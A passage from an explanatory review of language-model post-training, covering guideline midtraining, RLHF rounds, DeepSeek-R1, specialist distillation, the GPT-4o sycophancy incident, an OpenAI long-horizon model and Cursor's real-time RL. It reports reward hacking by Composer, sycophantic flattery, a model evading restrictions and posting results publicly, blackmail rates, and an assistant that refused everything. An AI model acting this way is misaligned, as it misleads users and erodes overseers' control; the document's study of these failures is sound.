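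The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of examples fitted both rules, so they contained no evidence for the Charter, and all 164 examples that distinguished between the rules favoured the one that conflicted with it. But a more balanced mixture, in which a tenth of the examples favoured each rule and the rest fitted both, also removed most of the documents' effect in both models.

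After the change, the Charter model could still recite the Charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the problem. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Knowing the guidelines can therefore go along with better conduct, but a small amount of later training can change the conduct without removing the knowledge.

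### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Guidelines in documents would be most valuable where developers can't supply examples. To test this, Baines and colleagues used task examples that always followed the Charter but never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The documents covered all seven. Models learned the five demonstrated rules fully even without the documents.

The larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the two remaining rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Many of the documents contained worked examples of these two rules. When the team replaced those documents with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models, so part of the benefit had come from the demonstrations in the documents.

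An experiment with an invented programming language, Python 4, gave a worse result, because practising some of the language's rules made the largest model less likely to use the rest. The documents described eight rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing AND and OR in capitals, but fine-tuning then demonstrated only four of them. The model used the other four in 75% of the relevant test problems before fine-tuning, but in only 50% after the longer of two fine-tuning runs.

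Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. For this test, Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot. After supervised fine-tuning on examples that fitted both rules, the Charter documents raised adherence by 34 percentage points over a comparison model. After reinforcement learning on the same task, the difference was only 8 points. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew anyway.

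Midtraining can also limit what a model learns from bad data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents saying that AIs may behave unsafely in a special context, marked by an invented word, but behave well elsewhere. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with the invented word in the system prompt. Without the word, the model misbehaved in 17% of cases on tests unrelated to the advice, compared with 41% for a model not trained on the documents. The method didn't work reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters. It also did no better overall than a simpler method without midtraining, in which the developer fine-tunes the model with a system prompt telling it to give harmful advice, then removes the prompt.

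### A supplement to later training

None of the experiments on chatbots dropped post-training. A base model that has read about good conduct still has to learn to answer questions, and examples taught the dispatchers' demonstrated rules more reliably than documents did. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training". They don't expect documents to prevent cheating, for instance, if reinforcement learning uses tasks that reward it. Post-training can also teach conduct that extends well beyond its examples, as Jagadeesh and colleagues found with their trait training. This weakens the argument that guidelines should be taught early because examples can't cover everything.

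Teaching guidelines early doesn't remove the need to repeat training either. A new base model has to be trained on the documents again, though the developer can reuse the text. If the guidelines change, the developer has to train on new documents and then normally redo the post-training that follows. Inserting the documents late reduces the amount of training needed. Tice and colleagues' shortest version took one billion tokens of extra training, half of them from new documents, whereas their base model took 550 billion.

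The public experiments differ from laboratories' practice, and the differences could strengthen or weaken the documents' effect. Tice and colleagues used small models and no reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues used larger models, but their general conversation training had a tenth as many tokens as the public recipe it came from, and they ran most conditions only once. A laboratory's longer post-training could reinforce the documents with many more good examples, but it could also contain far more than 164 examples that reward the wrong thing. Baines and colleagues accept that leading developers probably have better methods than the published ones used in their experiments.

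The laboratories' own results are closer to real practice but harder to check. OpenAI found little lasting effect with one set of documents and no safety training, while Anthropic found a lasting effect with different documents and later harmlessness training. Nobody has published a test that changes the documents while keeping the later training the same, so it isn't clear whether the documents or the later training made the difference.

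## Records of how deployed models are trained and updated

AI developers record in papers and incident reports how many times they trained a model on feedback, in what order, and what they changed when something went wrong. These documents rarely show how a different training process would have turned out, because a company that trains its chatbot in six rounds seldom trains a second copy in one round for comparison. Developers also choose what to publish.

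### Rounds of feedback before release

Anthropic eventually trained new versions of an early assistant with 52 billion parameters about once a week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke the model. The comparisons, of which there were about 162,000, covered answers from three kinds of model.

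| Model that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a prompt distilled into it, no RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Bai and colleagues kept collecting comparisons because their reward model became less reliable as the chatbot improved. To measure this, they split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two models' scores were similar until the chatbot had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. They attributed this gap to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers, which the first chatbot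 seldom produced. So each week they had crowdworkers compare the latest chatbot's answers, added the results to the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new chatbot.

The paper includes a controlled test of this procedure, which is unusual for a developer's record. The team trained two chatbots with the same settings and the same number of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000. The first chatbot's comparisons all came from the first row of the table, and the second's came equally from all three rows. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot, so the benefit didn't depend on having more data. The test can't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of the best-of-16 answers, since each supplied a third of the mixture.

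Many earlier versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their instructions to crowdworkers, so more of the same feedback would not have fixed it. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in the provocative conversations, so the model learned what to avoid but got little guidance on how to respond thoughtfully to a harmful request, and it could easily score well by refusing everything. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to change what it asked crowdworkers to choose in later work.

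Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 Chat before releasing it. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had used, in fourteen weekly batches. Like Anthropic, Meta wanted to keep its reward model accurate as the chatbot changed.

The first four versions used a simple form of reinforcement learning. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the next version learned to imitate the chosen answers. For the fifth, Meta added the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The third version, which had learned only from the second version's answers, struggled more with rhyming poems than earlier versions did. Meta then trained on the best answers from all previous versions and says that this solved the problem, though it gives no figures.

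The early versions also stopped following standing instructions, such as acting as a public figure, after a few turns. After the third version, Meta generated conversations with an instruction attached to every user message, then trained the model on copies that kept it only in the first message. The model then followed such instructions for more than 20 turns, including an instruction to answer in haiku, which the training hadn't covered.

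Meta's reward models scored Llama 2 Chat above ChatGPT from the third version onwards. When GPT-4, a more neutral judge, made the comparison, the latest version won a little over 60% of the time. In human evaluations, the largest Llama 2 Chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so the two were about equal. The reward models were still improving with more data at the end, so Meta probably stopped at five versions more because of time and budget than because it had reached a natural stopping point.

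*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pretraining. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and example answers, then applied supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. Annotators compared answers from two different models and sometimes edited the better answer. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for preference optimisation. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts harder. The report doesn't give the total number of comparisons, but about 82% were in general English, 7% concerned programming, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% other languages.

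The same report describes a new use, handling very long documents, that didn't require new comparisons. Llama 3 had learned to do this late in pretraining, but supervised fine-tuning on short texts alone made it much worse at it. Meta got the best results by making 0.1% of the fine-tuning data long examples written by earlier Llama models. The preference stage used only short texts, which did no harm as long as the fine-tuned model already handled long ones well, so annotators didn't have to read and judge book-length texts.

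In these projects, a new round generally meant training a new model. Bai and colleagues did this each time instead of continuing with the last one, and Meta began every new version of Llama 2 Chat from the base model. The developers reused the comparisons, the best old answers and what they had learned about instructions, but not the earlier chatbot's weights. For a developer, another round is therefore quite similar to post-training a successor model, except that the base model stays the same.

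### Checkable problems first, general conduct last

The classic recipe ended with reinforcement learning on human preferences. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose training relied mostly on a different kind of reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a base model by rewarding it for correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, which fixed rules could check. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, the team used four stages:

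1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, on selected reasoning answers and on other material such as writing.
4. A second run of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable problems with general requests and scored the general answers for helpfulness or safety.

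The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps with these rewards could lead the model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured.

Most of the feedback on helpfulness came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chatbot, which judged each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The team also trained a separate safety model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

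The paper reports scores after each stage, so it shows roughly what each one contributed.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (an AI judge's preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
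| ArenaHard (an AI judge's preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage improved mathematics scores only a little but greatly improved scores on the two preference tests. It also included more training on checkable problems, so the preference rewards may not account for all of the improvement. The gain on ArenaHard is the least surprising, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using that test's prompt format.

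### Many specialists, one model

When developers train one model on everything in sequence, improving one skill often damages another. They call this the see-saw effect. Several laboratories now train a separate specialist model for each skill and then combine the specialists. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced a widely copied method for this, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

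Xiaomi began with supervised fine-tuning on millions of examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming, web search and safety. The merging step works as follows:

1. A general model, called the student, receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
2. The system passes the prompt and the answer to one specialist, chosen by subject. A risky request, for example, goes to the safety specialist.
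3. The specialist doesn't write an answer. For every token in the student's answer, it supplies the probability that it would have given to that token at that point.
4. Training compares the two probabilities and makes the token more likely if the specialist rated it higher than the student did, or less likely if it rated it lower.
5. The updated student answers more prompts, and the process repeats.

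The signal for the token y_t, given the prompt x and the answer so far, is

log(π_specialist(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_student(y_t | x, y_<t))

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69, and training raises the student's probability. If the student gave 0.4 and the specialist gives 0.1, the signal is about −1.39 and the probability falls. The specialist replaces the reward model used in RLHF and gives feedback on each token instead of one score per answer. The developer can add a second reward for the whole answer, such as one for code that passes its tests. Ye and colleagues used much the same method to train a system prompt into a model.

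Xiaomi's results show how well the student absorbed the specialists' skills. In some rows the best available teacher was the student's own starting version.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
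| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The student matched or nearly matched its teachers in mathematics and programming, but it picked up only a third of the web-search specialist's advantage, and its creative writing got worse. Xiaomi's own figures therefore show that some of the trade-off between skills remains, although the company writes that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every area.

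Other developers have adopted similar methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas including mathematics, coding, agents and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, before a merger of this kind. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve specialists, eight for reasoning, coding and work with tools, and four for instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer). Each specialist has 250 billion parameters, too many for all twelve to fit on the training chips together, so the system swaps in whichever one a prompt needs. *P²-MOPD* (2026) also cites reports from NVIDIA and Kimi, and proposes a variant that blends the specialists' weights into the student during the same training.

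With this arrangement, a developer can improve safety by retraining the safety specialist and repeating the merger, without retraining the mathematics specialist. Xiaomi also suggests using the merged model as the starting point for better specialists, whose skills would then go into the next student. The developer still has to test every skill after each merger.

### Whether human feedback is still the final step

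RLHF in the strict sense, which uses a reward model trained on people's comparisons, is no longer always the last training step. R1's training ended with preference rewards, but another AI had judged the helpfulness pairs. Xiaomi's recipe ends by merging specialist models, after an AI judge has scored helpfulness and safety against written criteria. Human preference is one of Solar Open 2's twelve specialisms. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish less detail about their current models. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says that the latest GPT models also merge specialists, but cites no source.

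Post-training has grown a great deal relative to pretraining. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% as much computing as its pretraining. According to the *RLHF Book*, R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert's talk includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2026. Pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters in particular are estimates, and because all the figures are shares, the two companies may still be using more computing for pretraining than they did in 2024.

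Most of that 55% may not involve human feedback. Lambert points to long tasks and AI graders, which both use a lot of computing. In his figures from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, a typical instruction-following attempt took two minutes and one turn, while a typical software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Training on such long tasks uses far more computing than training on chat, however the attempts are graded.

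However, the amount of computing a training stage uses is a poor measure of its influence on the model. The last 400 steps of R1's training were a small part of the total, but they seem to have had a larger effect on how its answers read than any earlier training.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

A chatbot can get new post-training after release while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, mainly to its personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, which starts from a pretrained base model and ends with reinforcement learning on many reward signals at once. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them.

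The update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report testing it by retraining the model without the ratings.

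OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials are judged partly by thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn those ratings would probably do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

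The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. This required no new training because the old weights still existed. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch.

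Repeating post-training can therefore make a model worse in some way. The new run used a different mixture of rewards, and the model lost a quality that the previous version had.

### A model that worked for longer than its tests

In 2026 OpenAI found failures that appeared only when a model worked alone for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes them in an internal model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and during limited use inside the company it sometimes found ways around the restriction. In one case the user had told it to share its results only on Slack, but it followed the task's instructions to post them on a public website.

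OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because the company had designed them with shorter tasks in mind. It paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained the model specifically to remember them. OpenAI says the model then stayed aligned for longer. The company also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, because a series of steps can add up to something the user would never have approved, even if each step looks harmless.

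When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before the report came out. The report gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the monitor. It does show that a developer added training for a new kind of task only after watching the model at work. Nothing in it suggests that OpenAI repeated all of post-training to fix the problem.

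### New weights every few hours

The nearest thing to continual training in these records comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI models built in. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it updates Composer, its model for writing and editing software, as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version.
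2. It converts what users did into rewards. A complaint in the next message, for example, suggests that an answer was poor.
3. It calculates how to adjust the weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs its usual tests and releases the new version if nothing has got significantly worse.

The speed serves the same purpose as the weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta. When a cycle takes only a few hours, nearly all the feedback is on answers from the model being trained. User behavior is also hard to simulate, while the computer on which Composer runs its commands is fairly easy to simulate.

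In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and waited 10.3% less. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the length of the test. "As often as every five hours" is also the fastest pace and may not be the usual one. Cursor updates its autocomplete model, Tab, in a similar way, and says it takes one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. A new Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

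Fast training on users' behaviour gave Composer new ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a faulty tool call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

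Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks don't last long with real users, who want to get their work done and notice when a model doesn't help. That is plausible for software, where users can see whether the code runs. The GPT-4o update is a reason to be cautious about applying the argument elsewhere, since people who ask for personal advice may reward an answer that doesn't help them.

Cursor still runs larger rounds of training as well as frequent small updates. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the improvement between them came from training after the base model was finished. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on their own programmers' behaviour. Each organisation would then be a new use with its own continuing training,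 whereas a shared model with a system prompt avoids this separate training.
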